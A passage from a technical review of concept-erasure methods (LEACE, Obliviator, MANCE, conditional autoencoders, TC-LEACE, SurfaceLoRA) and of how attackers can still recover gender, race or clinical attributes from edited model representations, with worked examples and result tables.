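| Country, Stack Overflow | 11.5 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 67.4% → 65.1% |
| Country, Mathematics | 9.7 | 7.1 | 4.2 | 61.0% → 57.1% |
| Country, Super User | 7.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 63.4% → 62.5% |
| Country, English | 10.1 | 9.8 | 9.4 | 59.3% → 57.8% |
| Gender, Stack Overflow | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 56.7% → 54.3% |
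| Gender, Mathematics | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 54.7% → 53.3% |
| Gender, Super User | 11.6 | 11.6 | 10.4 | 58.8% → 58.1% |
| Gender, English | 9.9 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 54.3% → 52.4% |

For country, self-descriptions worked better than labels in three of four communities. Removing 50 random directions changed the country gaps by less than one point, so the choice of directions mattered. Letting SAL also remove 50 directions barely improved its country results on Stack Overflow and Mathematics, which supports the researchers' explanation that biographies contain cues a country label misses.

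However, some of the improvement may come from worse predictions. Half of the answers in each test were helpful, so guessing is right 50% of the time and produces no gap. On Mathematics, H-SAL reduced the classifier's advantage over guessing by more than a third.

The gender results show no clear benefit. The Super User test set for gender had only 376 answers, and the 95% interval for the original gap runs from about 5 to 22 points, a range far wider than the 1.2-point reduction. The gender labels were also weak, because Shao and colleagues inferred them by matching display names to lists of names given to babies born in England and Wales since 1996. The helpfulness classifiers in this part of the test were not much better than guessing.

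H-SAL also lacks LEACE's guarantee. It removes only the 50 directions most closely tied to the self-descriptions, so part of the difference between women's and men's means may remain. It may also remove directions that reflect a user's expertise, since people mention their jobs and degrees in the same self-descriptions. The researchers scored the method by accuracy and the gap, neither of which measures whether a probe could still find gender or country afterwards. Checking that, or even measuring the gap, requires attribute labels for at least some people.

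The method also does not avoid identification, because it works only if the self-descriptions reveal the attribute. Shao and colleagues confirmed that they do. Probes predicted gender from the self-descriptions with 62% to 75% accuracy, and country, out of five, with 48% to 67% accuracy. The researchers warn that others could misuse methods like theirs to profile users or infer private attributes. An organisation that holds biographies but no attribute labels can use the same text to reduce the influence of nationality on its decisions or to estimate each user's nationality.

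## Erasing an attribute against every kind of classifier

Linear erasure can leave an attribute fully readable to nonlinear classifiers. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) removed gender from word embeddings with a linear method, then trained new classifiers, called attackers, to recover it. The linear attacker was right 54% of the time, close to guessing. The paper's introduction reports over 99% accuracy for a nonlinear attacker. Its detailed results are slightly lower, at 97% for a neural network with one hidden layer and 93% to 98% for most attackers that used kernels, which compare representations in a way that can detect curved patterns.

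For example, suppose each person is a dot on a sheet of paper, with the men's dots filling a small disc and the women's dots forming a ring around it. Both groups have their mean at the centre of the disc, so LEACE would leave every dot where it is. A circle drawn between the disc and the ring would still separate the groups perfectly, although no straight line can.

Groups of real representations can also differ in spread. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) studied short biographies in 13 language models. They applied LEACE and then removed the two directions along which the spread of women's and men's representations differed most. A small neural network still predicted gender 14.8 percentage points better than always guessing the larger group.

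### Independence and its price

Full, or nonlinear, guardedness requires the edited representation $Z$ and the attribute $A$ to be statistically independent:

$$P(Z \in S \mid A=a) = P(Z \in S) \quad \text{for every region } S \text{ and every group } a$$

Independence means that a woman and a man are equally likely to appear in any given part of the space. The disc fails this test because it contains all of the men and none of the women. Under independence, no classifier, linear or nonlinear, does better than always guessing the same gender. Linear guardedness requires only equal means, which is why *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) includes nonlinear attackers in its tests. Independence applies only to the representation on its own, so an attacker who also knows a person's profession may be able to predict gender from the two together.

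An eraser can achieve independence trivially by giving everyone the same representation. The difficulty lies in keeping everything else, and *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a ceiling on how much an eraser can keep:

$$I(Z;X) \le H(X \mid A)$$

The left side is the information $Z$ carries about the original representation $X$. The right side is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains for someone who knows the person's gender.

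In a simple example, a model has only four possible representations, $x_1$ and $x_2$ for women and $x_3$ and $x_4$ for men. If 70% of women are at $x_1$ and 70% of men are at $x_3$, an eraser can send $x_1$ and $x_3$ to $z_1$, and $x_2$ and $x_4$ to $z_2$. Then 70% of each gender is at $z_1$, so $Z$ contains no information about gender. Anyone who knows the gender from another source can still recover the original representation exactly from $Z$, so the eraser keeps as much information as possible while fully removing gender.

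Now suppose that 50% of women are at $x_1$ and 90% of men at $x_3$. To even out the shares, the eraser has to send some of the men at $x_3$ to $z_2$ at random, where they mix with the men from $x_4$. This still hides gender perfectly but loses some other information. On synthetic data, the paper's method reached the ceiling only when the groups' distributions had matching shares. LEACE and INLP kept much of the original information but leaked the attribute. Two earlier nonlinear methods hid it well but squeezed the representations into a small region and lost much of their content.

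### Training against an adversary

In adversarial training, an eraser and a classifier that predicts the attribute are trained against each other. R-LACE does this with linear classifiers, and *Kernelized Concept Erasure* extended the method to nonlinear ones. A kernel calculates how similar two representations would be if each had many more entries, without writing those entries out. For a representation of two numbers, one common polynomial kernel corresponds to a space of six dimensions, including the square of each number. The two squares add up to the squared distance from the centre, so a flat boundary in the larger space can separate the disc from the ring. Ravfogel and colleagues did the adversarial training in such a space, then trained a neural network to map the edited representations back to the original space.

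When the attacker used the same kernel and settings as the eraser, its average accuracy fell from over 99% to between 49% and 75%, depending on the kernel. But a neural network with one hidden layer recovered gender with 97% accuracy whichever kernel the eraser used, and an attacker with a polynomial kernel reached 98% when the eraser used a polynomial kernel with different settings. Combining several kernels did not help either.

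Erasure looked much more effective on a test of stereotyped word associations, which measures whether men's names are closer to scientific fields and women's names to artistic ones. The score fell from 1.56 to about 0.74 for every kernel, including the linear one, so a common measure of bias can fall by about half while classifiers can still predict gender almost perfectly.

### Measuring dependence directly

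Another approach is to measure the dependence between representation and attribute and train the eraser to reduce it. The usual measure is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). It searches for smooth functions of the representation that vary together with functions of the attribute, and adds up the squared strengths of all such relationships. With equally many women and men, and a gender similarity of 1 for a matching pair and 0 otherwise, its estimate from $n$ people is

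$$\text{HSIC} = \frac{1}{2n^2}\Big(\sum_{\text{same gender}} k(z_i,z_j) \;-\! \sum_{\text{different gender}} k(z_i,z_j)\Big)$$

where $k$ is the kernel's similarity score and the sums run over all ordered pairs, including each person paired with themselves. HSIC is positive when people of the same gender have more similar representations than people of different genders.

In a one-dimensional version of the disc and the ring, two men are at 0 and two women are at −1 and 1. With the linear kernel $k = z_i z_j$, the same-gender pairs and the different-gender pairs both add up to 0, so HSIC is 0 and doesn't detect the difference between the groups. With the Gaussian kernel $k = e^{-(z_i-z_j)^2}$, the same-gender pairs add up to 6.04 and the different-gender pairs to 2.94. HSIC is the difference divided by 32, or about 0.097. For Gaussian and similar kernels, HSIC over the whole population is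 zero exactly when representation and attribute are independent. In a finite sample, HSIC detects smooth patterns best, so a low value is weaker evidence of independence than it might appear.

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) introduces Obliviator, an eraser built around this measure. In each round, a small neural network first rewrites the representations to lower their HSIC with gender while keeping their HSIC with the original representations high. If profession labels are available, it also keeps HSIC with profession high. The method then finds smooth functions of the rewritten representations that vary strongly with the content worth keeping and have no covariance with gender. The values of these functions become the input to the next round.

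The rounds are needed because a single network trained on the same objective stopped improving before it had removed all the gender information. The experiment also shows that testing with only one kind of classifier can mislead. After one pass through a network with four hidden layers, neural attackers did no better than chance, but a support vector machine, a classifier based on kernels, still reached about 80%. When Akbari and colleagues reduced the number of dimensions and retrained the neural attackers, they matched the support vector machine, so the information had still been present in a form that was hard for neural networks to learn. In their main tests, Akbari and colleagues therefore ran three neural networks and seven support vector machines and reported the best of the ten scores.

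*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* combines LEACE with a nonlinear stage and uses a related measure of the distance between the groups' distributions. The nonlinear stage is an orthogonal projection, which has far fewer adjustable parameters than a neural network. Training the projection does not explicitly make the groups' means equal, so the method first applies LEACE to equalize them.

### Keeping edits close to natural representations

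A nonlinear eraser can also do damage by moving representations to places where no real text would put them. Avitan and colleagues assume that natural representations occupy a thin, curved region of the space, and that edits which stay within it will preserve more of the other content. Their method, MANCE, works as follows:

1. Train a neural network to predict gender from the current representations.
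2. For each representation, calculate the direction in which a small move would change that prediction fastest.
3. Find the nearest unedited representations and the main directions in which they differ from one another.
4. Keep only the part of the move that lies along those directions, giving more weight to directions in which the neighbours vary more.
5. Make the move, but by no more than a tenth of the average distance to the neighbours.

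MANCE repeats steps 2 to 5 for 60 rounds and retrains the network every eight rounds, because each edit can expose gender information that the previous network had not used. The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and removes the two directions of unequal spread.

To test the assumption, the researchers removed the restriction to natural directions and used edits of about the same strength. Average leakage across gender and two other concepts rose from at most 1.6 points above chance to between 6 and 10. That average excludes many of the unrestricted edits because they did too much damage.

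MANCE has a practical advantage over Obliviator because its output keeps the original number of dimensions and can go straight back into the model. But it needs a store of unedited representations in which to find neighbours for every new input, so an employer using it to hide gender would have to keep a collection from which gender is easy to read.

### Rebuilding the input from everything except the attribute

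*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, October 2026) criticised how Obliviator preserves content. Shrinking all the numbers in a representation by the same factor lowers its HSIC with the original but destroys no information, so HSIC is an unreliable measure of what an eraser keeps. Obliviator rescales its representations, but Simai and colleagues consider this only a partial remedy.

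They use a conditional autoencoder instead. An encoder $e$ turns the original representation $X$ into a shorter one, $Z$, with 512 numbers. A decoder $d$ receives $Z$ together with the person's gender and tries to rebuild $X$. Training minimises

$$\text{average of } \lVert X - d(Z,A)\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\text{HSIC}(Z,A)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the second penalises any dependence on gender, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The decoder receives gender separately, so $Z$ only has to contain the other information needed for reconstruction.

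The accompanying theorem concerns an ideal case, in which $Z$ is independent of gender and the decoder rebuilds $X$ without error. It states that $Z$ then keeps as much information about $X$ as any gender-independent representation computed from $X$ can. The core of the proof is short. If $Z$ is a function of $X$ and independent of $A$, then

$$I(X;Z) = H(X \mid A) - H(X \mid Z,A)$$

Perfect reconstruction means that $Z$ and $A$ together determine $X$, so the last term is zero and $Z$ reaches the upper bound from *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*. The theorem assumes that gender has been removed from $Z$ and proves that no other information has been lost. It does not show that training will remove gender.

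The theory also assumes that gender is independent of the other information worth keeping. The groups' distributions would then match one for one, as in the example where both genders split 70 to 30. The assumption fails for biographies because women and men are unevenly spread across professions. If experience as a nurse predicts gender, no representation can keep all the information about that experience without revealing something about gender.

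Simai and colleagues tested this in a simulation with three hidden quantities, tying one of them more and more closely to a four-group attribute. An attacker trying to guess the attribute did no better than chance throughout, and the two unrelated quantities survived almost intact. The tied quantity gradually disappeared as the dependence grew, but most of it remained at moderate levels. This is reassuring about leakage, but the simulation has far fewer dimensions than a language model.

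Independence also has to hold in the whole population, but the evidence is against this. The researchers erased a race label inferred from dialect from representations of tweets, then tested for independence using two collections and 20 separate samples of each size. At a 5% significance level, about one test in 20 would reject independence even if it held.

| Tweets per sample | Independence rejected, first collection | Independence rejected, second collection |
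|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2,000 | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 5,000 | 13 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

Erasure reduced HSIC at least 67-fold, but some dependence remained, and tests on larger samples detected it more often. An attacker with many labeled examples is therefore more dangerous than tests on small datasets suggest.

Training does not reach the ideal either, because it uses a finite sample and is not guaranteed to find the best solution. When the researchers replaced a language model's internal states with reconstructed ones while it wrote text, small errors accumulated. In one model, perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is, rose from 3.44 to 2,807. Simai and colleagues also prove a bound for imperfect reconstruction, but it limits only the loss of other content, not how much of the attribute leaks when independence is approximate.

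### Results on biographies

Researchers have tested all three methods on the biographies that Belrose and colleagues used to test LEACE. The studies used different attackers, samples and rules for choosing the best result, so results are comparable only within a study.

After Akbari and colleagues applied their method, Obliviator, the best of their ten attackers predicted gender with close to 53.7% accuracy, which is what always guessing "man" would achieve, since 53.7% of the people in the data are men. The strongest earlier method in their comparison left accuracy 8 points above that level with BERT's original representations and 14 points above it when BERT had been fine-tuned to predict profession. Obliviator also reduced the gap between women and men in profession prediction, from 0.157 to 0.046 for BERT and from 0.152 to 0.066 for DeepSeek's 7B model.

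Avitan and colleagues limited how much profession accuracy an eraser could lose. MANCE++ brought the attacker's accuracy at predicting gender to within half a point of chance in three of 13 language models when the limit was one point, and in 12 when it was five. Obliviator did so in none under either limit. The attacker was always the same type of small neural network, trained on 7,200 biographies. Because the support vector machine reached 80% where neural networks failed, a score near chance against this attacker is weak evidence that gender is gone. The researchers also picked the best round of each multi-round eraser by its score on the test data, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new biographies.

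Simai and colleagues compared the autoencoder with Obliviator at similar levels of gender leakage. They used a neural attacker with five hidden layers and kept the best of three training runs. The ranges for Obliviator cover its versions with and without profession labels, while the autoencoder used none. All figures are approximate.

| Model | Gender accuracy after erasure | Profession accuracy, unedited | Profession accuracy, autoencoder | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
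|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 81% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | not reported | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57% | 85% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63% | 83% | 81% | 66–74% |

The autoencoder kept more profession information in every row. On Llama, it lost little of this information partly because it did not fully erase gender. The attacker was still about nine points more accurate than always guessing the same gender. On BERT, three other kinds of attacker identified gender with 54% to 57% accuracy, so the result does not depend on one attacker design. However, it is the best of five training runs, and an engineer could not count on matching it. Neither of the two newer studies tested the other's method, so it is unknown whether MANCE or the autoencoder works better.

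### What determines the cost

Erasing an attribute lowers task accuracy much more when the attribute and the task are closely linked in the data. Akbari and colleagues varied this link in tweets labeled for sentiment and dialect. When both dialects were equally common among happy and sad tweets, reducing the accuracy of dialect prediction to 55% lowered sentiment accuracy only from 75.4% to 74.5%. When 80% of happy tweets were in African-American English and 80% of sad tweets were in Standard American English, the same level of erasure lowered sentiment accuracy from 72.4% to 57.8%. Collecting more balanced data before fitting an eraser may therefore preserve more accuracy than choosing a better eraser.

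Photographs show the same pattern. Avitan and colleagues erased each of 40 facial attributes in turn and checked the damage to five others. When the five were those least correlated with the erased attribute, MANCE++ kept the loss within one point for 39 of the 40. When they were the most correlated, as lipstick is with being labeled male, it did so for only 19.

Obliviator reduced profession accuracy less on DeepSeek and Llama than on BERT, and when it used profession labels, the loss on DeepSeek was mild even at full erasure. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the loss reflects how a particular model entangles the two attributes and need not reflect an unavoidable link between them in the world. They also warn against erasing attributes that a task needs, such as age in healthcare, because the model may then rely on gender or race instead.

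### The decoder can also change a person's gender

The decoder that shows what the autoencoder has kept will accept any gender label. Give it the erased representation of a woman's biography with the label "male", and it produces a representation of the same biography as if a man were its subject:

$$x' = d(e(x),\, a')$$

Simai and colleagues present this conversion as a by-product, since it requires no further training. They tested it with a gender classifier trained on unedited biographies. In BERT, DeepSeek and Llama, the classifier labeled at least 99.9% of the representations converted from female to male as male, and at least 99.4% of those converted from male to female as female. A new profession classifier trained on the converted representations came within about 0.6 percentage points of the accuracy on unedited ones.

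The conversion also changes what a model writes. The researchers had Llama 2 7B continue biographies and replaced its internal state once with a converted one. Words of the new gender then became more likely than words of the old in 99.2% of cases. For longer texts, they add only the difference between two reconstructions to the original state $h$, which cancels much of the reconstruction error:

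$$h' = h + \beta\,\big[d(e(h),a') - d(e(h),a)\big]$$

With $\beta = 1$, perplexity rose only from 2.28 to 2.46, and no words marking the original gender remained in the output. An auditor could use such conversions to check whether a hiring model would treat a female applicant differently if she were presented as a man, but a company could also use them to make a chatbot treat a woman as a man without her knowledge.

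A full replacement would also make it harder for someone who later inspects the stored states to tell the gender of the person in the original text. New attackers recovered the original gender from the converted states in 63% of cases, compared with 78% for untouched states and 89% to 99% after simpler conversion methods.

The researchers tested conversion for gender and toxic language but not for ethnicity, though the design isn't limited to those two. The autoencoders they trained to erase race labels from tweets have the same kind of decoder, which takes the race label as an input.

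## What can still be recovered after erasure

An erasure guarantee applies to one dataset, one class of classifiers and one representation. Outside those limits, an attacker can often still recover the attribute. A representation can therefore score perfectly on a test within those limits and still reveal gender or ethnicity.

### A probe at chance on the fitting data

LEACE, by construction, gives all groups the same mean in the data used to fit it. Logistic regression trained to predict gender from those same edited representations can do no better than give everyone the same prediction, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. This score confirms that the software works, but it would be the same even if the eraser performed badly on new people.

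*Erasing the Wrong Thing* measured the difference on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs with labels such as smiling, wearing earrings and male. For each of 85 pairs of labels, the researchers treated one label as the permitted task and the other as the sensitive attribute, and applied LEACE to representations from four image models. A linear probe trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE scored exactly 0.5 every time. Linear attackers trained and tested on photographs of other people averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the model, and small neural networks averaged between 0.863 and 0.903.

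The linear attackers beat chance because LEACE only estimates the difference between the groups' means, and the error in that estimate remains in new data. Suppose that a representation has $d$ entries, that the engineer fits the eraser on $n$ people, and that a share $p$ of them belong to one group. If the original difference was large compared with the error, the squared distance left between the means, measured after whitening, is roughly

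$$\frac{d-1}{n\,p(1-p)}$$

With 768 entries and 10,000 people, half of them women, this is 767/2,500, or about 0.31. If the groups are bell-shaped, a linear classifier that found exactly the right direction would reach an AUROC of about 0.65. With 100,000 people, the AUROC falls to 0.55. A real attacker will do worse because they have to estimate the direction. Small groups get the least protection. If an ethnic group makes up only 1% of those 100,000 people, the same calculation gives an AUROC of 0.73.

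### Classifiers that choose among several answers

Many systems end with a linear step that chooses one of several answers, such as a profession or the next word. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) shows that when there are more than two possible answers, the chosen answer can reveal gender even if no linear classifier can detect gender in the input to that step. An attribute is log-linearly guarded if no log-linear model (logistic regression or its extension to several categories) can predict it better than a constant guess.

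Suppose that women's representations lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and men's at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with equal numbers at each point. Both groups have their mean at (0, 0), so the representations are guarded. A system then sorts people into four categories by computing four scores, with weights (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), and choosing the category with the highest score. A woman at (1, 1) scores 2, 0, −2 and 0 and goes into the first category. Women at (−1, −1) go into the third, and the men go into the second and fourth. Anyone who sees a person's category therefore knows their gender.

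Each of the four scores has the same average for women and men. The leak comes from picking the highest score, which is a nonlinear step.

A system with only two answers cannot leak in this way if guardedness is defined by accuracy. A linear classifier's yes or no depends on which side of a flat boundary a person falls, so guessing gender from the answer is itself a linear classification of gender. Suppose that half of all applicants are women and a system invites 60% of the men and 50% of the women. Guessing "man" for everyone invited and "woman" for everyone else is right 55% of the time. So if no linear classifier can exceed 52%, the two invitation rates can differ by at most four percentage points. Ravfogel and colleagues proved this bound in general form. LEACE does not guarantee this bound because it limits loss, not accuracy, as the earlier example of unequal interview rates showed.

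The researchers tested both cases on short biographies, using BERT representations from which R-LACE had removed gender. Ordinary classifiers that chose between two professions revealed little about gender. They then trained two classifiers as a pair. The first sorted biographies into categories, and the second predicted gender from the category alone. With four to eight categories, the pair recovered gender almost completely.

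Training had shaped those categories to carry gender, so they were not professions. The experiment proves that such a leak is possible, but not that an ordinary profession classifier has one. A company that wanted to discriminate could deliberately train a classifier like the one in the experiment and give its categories neutral names, such as "applicant type A".

### What the permitted answer reveals by itself

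Suppose a hospital shares representations of chest X-rays so that others can train models to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, which drains the air around the lung. Anyone who learns the diagnosis can therefore make a good guess about whether the patient had a tube, and no edit to the representation can prevent this. Statisticians call this imputation, which means filling in an unknown value from known ones.

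*Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) compared imputation with attacks that use a trained model to infer an attribute of the people in its training data. For race in census data, always guessing the most common value was right 78% of the time. Imputation, which predicted race from the other census answers without access to the model, was right 82% of the time. The best attack using only the model's outputs was right 83% of the time, so nearly all of its success came from correlations between race and the other answers.

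Access to the model's internals helped attackers who had little data. Jayaraman and Evans looked for the neurons whose activity correlated most strongly with the sensitive value, then used them to pick the 100 patients in a Texas hospital dataset who were most likely to be Hispanic. These are the shares of correct picks:

| Records available to the attacker | Imputation | Attack using outputs | Attack using neurons |
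|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

With 5,000 records, the differences were within the margin of error. With 50, using the neurons doubled the share of correct picks, because the model had learned population patterns that the attacker could not have learned from so few records. The result of a comparison with imputation therefore depends on how much data we assume the attacker already has.

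Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, use the term "fundamental leakage" for the part of the leakage that nobody can avoid. In one set of photographs, for example, the label "attractive" had a correlation of −0.31 with the label "male". Someone who agrees to have a service rate their attractiveness might not expect the rating to reveal anything about their gender.

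Stadler and colleagues then asked whether a representation could leak nothing about any attribute beyond this unavoidable part. They proved that no useful representation can do this if every answer to the task is possible for every input, as with subjective or error-prone labels. For example, if a representation raises accuracy on the task from 50% to 80%, a factor of 1.6, an attacker who already has the task's answer can use the representation to predict some attribute about 1.6 times as accurately, or better, than from the answer alone.

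The theorem doesn't specify the attribute, which may be an artificial combination of features of no practical interest, so it leaves open whether an eraser can remove gender alone. In experiments with 12 labels, however, the attributes that leaked were recognisable. For example, a model trained to detect smiling produced representations that helped an attacker predict the label "white". When the researchers trained a model to hide the attribute that leaked most, they could always find another attribute for which the representation helped an attacker more than it helped with the intended task.

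For a yes-or-no task and a yes-or-no attribute, we can calculate how well imputation works. Let $q_1$ be the share of people with the attribute for whom the task's answer is yes, and $q_0$ the same share among people without it. Ranking people by the answer alone gives

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{|q_1-q_0|}{2}$$

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* calls this the imputation ceiling and applies it to 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. Pneumothorax is present in about 88% of the images that show a chest tube and 11% of those that don't. In a random pair with one image of each kind, the diagnosis ranks the two correctly if only the image with the tube shows pneumothorax, which happens in 0.88 × 0.89, or 78.3%, of cases. In another 20.4%, both images have the same diagnosis, and a coin toss gets half of those right. Predicting the tube from the diagnosis alone, without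 seeing the representations, therefore gives an AUROC of about 0.885.

### What the representation adds to the answer

Conditional leakage is the information a representation contains about an attribute beyond what can be inferred from the answer to the permitted task. An auditor can find it only by comparing people with the same answer, such as patients who all have pneumothorax.

A representation can pass the strictest overall test and still leak completely in this sense. Let the diagnosis and the presence of a tube be two independent coin tosses, and let the edited representation be a single number, 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. This is the exclusive-or function. The number is 1 half of the time for patients with a tube and half of the time for patients without one, so it is fully independent of tube status. The diagnosis alone reveals nothing about the tube either. But anyone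 who has both can work out with certainty whether the patient had a tube:

| Diagnosis | Representation | Tube |
|---|---|---|
| no | 0 | no |
| no | 1 | yes |
| yes | 0 | yes |
| yes | 1 | no |

The diagnosis and the tube are unrelated in that example. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* proved a stricter limit in November 2026 for cases where the two are related. If an eraser keeps any linear information about the task, the result cannot be linearly guarded both overall and within each task group.

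The proof needs only averages. Take any linear score computed from the edited representations and suppose that it is guarded within each group. Among patients with pneumothorax, those with and without a tube then have the same average score, $g_1$. Among patients without pneumothorax, they likewise share an average, $g_0$. Averaging over both diagnoses gives

$$\text{tube: } g_0+q_1(g_1-g_0) \qquad\qquad \text{no tube: } g_0+q_0(g_1-g_0)$$

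These differ by $(q_1-q_0)(g_1-g_0)$, and overall guardedness requires this difference to be zero. Since $q_1$ and $q_0$ are not equal, $g_1$ must equal $g_0$, so the score no longer separates patients with pneumothorax from those without it.

LEACE enforces overall guardedness, so it has to give up the other kind. Suppose that after LEACE a diagnostic score is still one point higher for patients with pneumothorax, whether or not they have a tube. To make the overall averages equal, patients with a tube must score 0.77 lower than patients who have the same diagnosis but no tube, because 0.88 − 0.11 = 0.77. If we set the score for patients with neither condition at 0, the four averages are:

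| | No tube | Tube |
|---|---|---|
| No pneumothorax | 0 | −0.77 |
| Pneumothorax | 1 | 0.23 |

The average for tube patients is 0.88 × 0.23 + 0.12 × (−0.77) = 0.11, the same as for the others, so LEACE has equalized the averages as intended. But within each row, the score now shows whether a patient has a tube. The edit has also damaged the diagnosis, because a treated pneumothorax, at 0.23, is hard to tell from an X-ray with neither condition.

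SPLINCE, which is designed to preserve the covariance with the task, has the same problem. A second version of the proof uses whole distributions instead of average scores and covers the nonlinear erasers. If a representation is fully independent of the tube but contains any information about the diagnosis, a person who knows the diagnosis can always learn something about the tube from it.

### Erasing within task groups

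The same researchers developed task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), which gives up overall guardedness to get guardedness within groups. It calculates the covariance between the representations and the attribute separately for each answer to the task. This produces at most two directions, which TC-LEACE removes with the LEACE formula. The edit is the same for every patient, so the hospital doesn't need a new patient's diagnosis to apply it. But fitting it requires data on both the attribute and the diagnosis for each patient, with enough patients in all four combinations.

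In the main test on the chest X-rays, the representations came from RAD-DINO, a model trained on such images. The attackers had the tube status of some patients and had to infer it for others, as a participating hospital might do using its own records. The "best attacker" is whichever of logistic regression and a neural network did better on validation data. All figures are AUROCs:

| Measurement | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
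|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the representation alone (best attacker) | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis (best attacker) | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis (linear attacker) | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax with a tube against neither, linear classifier | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
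| Pneumothorax without a tube against neither, linear classifier | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the representations still revealed more than the diagnosis. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the attacker that saw only the representation reached 0.771. Its overall score was 0.804, well below the measured imputation ceiling of 0.886, so an auditor who compared only those two numbers would wrongly conclude that nothing beyond the diagnosis had leaked. LEACE had weakened the information about the diagnosis, which the attacker would otherwise have used, and this lowered the overall score much more than it protected patients with the same diagnosis. An attack that scores above the ceiling therefore proves conditional leakage, but a lower score cannot rule it out.

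The overall test also exaggerates how much more TC-LEACE leaks than the other eraser. TC-LEACE scores 0.857 against 0.804 because it keeps the association that the diagnosis reveals anyway. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the best attacker did about equally well against both erasers, and the linear attacker did only slightly better against TC-LEACE.

TC-LEACE is much better than LEACE for diagnosis with a linear classifier, lowering AUROC by only 0.042 compared with 0.176. As expected from the toy scores, LEACE harmed detection of treated cases most. But LEACE lowered a neural network's AUROC by only 0.021, so a hospital whose partners use neural networks has little to gain from switching to TC-LEACE.

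Neither method stopped nonlinear attackers. Even linear attackers beat chance within the diagnosis groups after TC-LEACE, because the hospital had fitted the eraser on different patients. In a later exploratory analysis, the researchers fitted both erasers on the representations they released. A linear attacker then scored 0.502 and 0.483 in the two groups after TC-LEACE, compared with 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE. The neural network still reached 0.655 after TC-LEACE and 0.740 after LEACE.

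These results come from one pair of conditions at one hospital, and some of the groups are small. Each test set had only 34 images with a tube but no pneumothorax, and the eraser estimated one of its two directions from about 100 such images. Two other image models gave similar results.

One published defence made the leak worse. It uses regression to predict each representation from the patient's tube status, then subtracts the prediction. This shifts the representations of all patients with a tube by one fixed amount and those of all patients without a tube by another, as does the variant of LEACE that needs each person's label. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the neural network's AUROC rose from 0.877 to 0.944 for RAD-DINO and from 0.803 to 0.946 for another medical model, BiomedCLIP. The method shifts representations by the overall difference between the groups. Much of that difference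 comes from the diagnosis, so among patients with the same diagnosis, that part of the shift adds a new marker of who had the tube.

On CelebA, LEACE left between 91.5% and 97.3% of the conditional leakage in place, depending on the image model, and TC-LEACE left slightly less. TC-LEACE's advantage for the task depended on how closely the task label and the sensitive label were related. Most of the task loss from overall guardedness occurs in comparisons between photographs with different values of the sensitive label. TC-LEACE removed about two-thirds of that loss in the third of label pairs with the strongest associations. In the weakest third, it did slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it removes two directions instead of one. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. TC-LEACE therefore seems worth using when the task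 and the attribute are strongly associated, as with a disease and its treatment.

### Cleaning one vector does not clean another

In the experiments so far, researchers attacked the same vector that the eraser had edited. A working system may store several exported vectors for each document, often with looser access controls than the document itself. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied such a system, which uses Llama 3.1 8B to summarise hospital stays.

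They examined two vectors that such a system might keep. One was the representation of the last token before the model starts writing, which a hospital might log to monitor the system. The other was the average over all tokens in the prompt, called a pooled vector, which is common in search systems. Attackers tried to predict the race listed in the patient's health record. There were five groups of equal size, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. These labels are administrative categories and may differ from how patients describe themselves.

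To protect the last-token vector, Liu and colleagues developed SurfaceLoRA. It leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights, using a standard technique called LoRA. During training, a classifier tries to predict race from the chosen vector, and the added weights minimise

$$L_{\text{summary}} - \lambda\, L_{\text{race}}$$

$L_{\text{summary}}$ measures how badly the model predicts the reference summary, $L_{\text{race}}$ is the race classifier's loss, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favours hiding race. The researchers saved versions of the model along the way and used validation data to choose the one with the best summaries among those that leaked little. They then trained new attackers:

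| What the attacker sees | Accuracy (chance is 0.20) |
|---|---|
| Last-token vector, no protection | 0.21–0.24 |
| Last-token vector, SurfaceLoRA | 0.203 |
| Last-token vector, after 800 more training steps | about 0.228 |
| Pooled vector, no protection | about 0.32 |
| Pooled vector, SurfaceLoRA aimed at the last token | about 0.32 |
| Pooled vector, SurfaceLoRA aimed at the pooled vector | 0.308 |
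| Summaries written by the protected model | 0.299 |
| Summaries written by clinicians | 0.298 |

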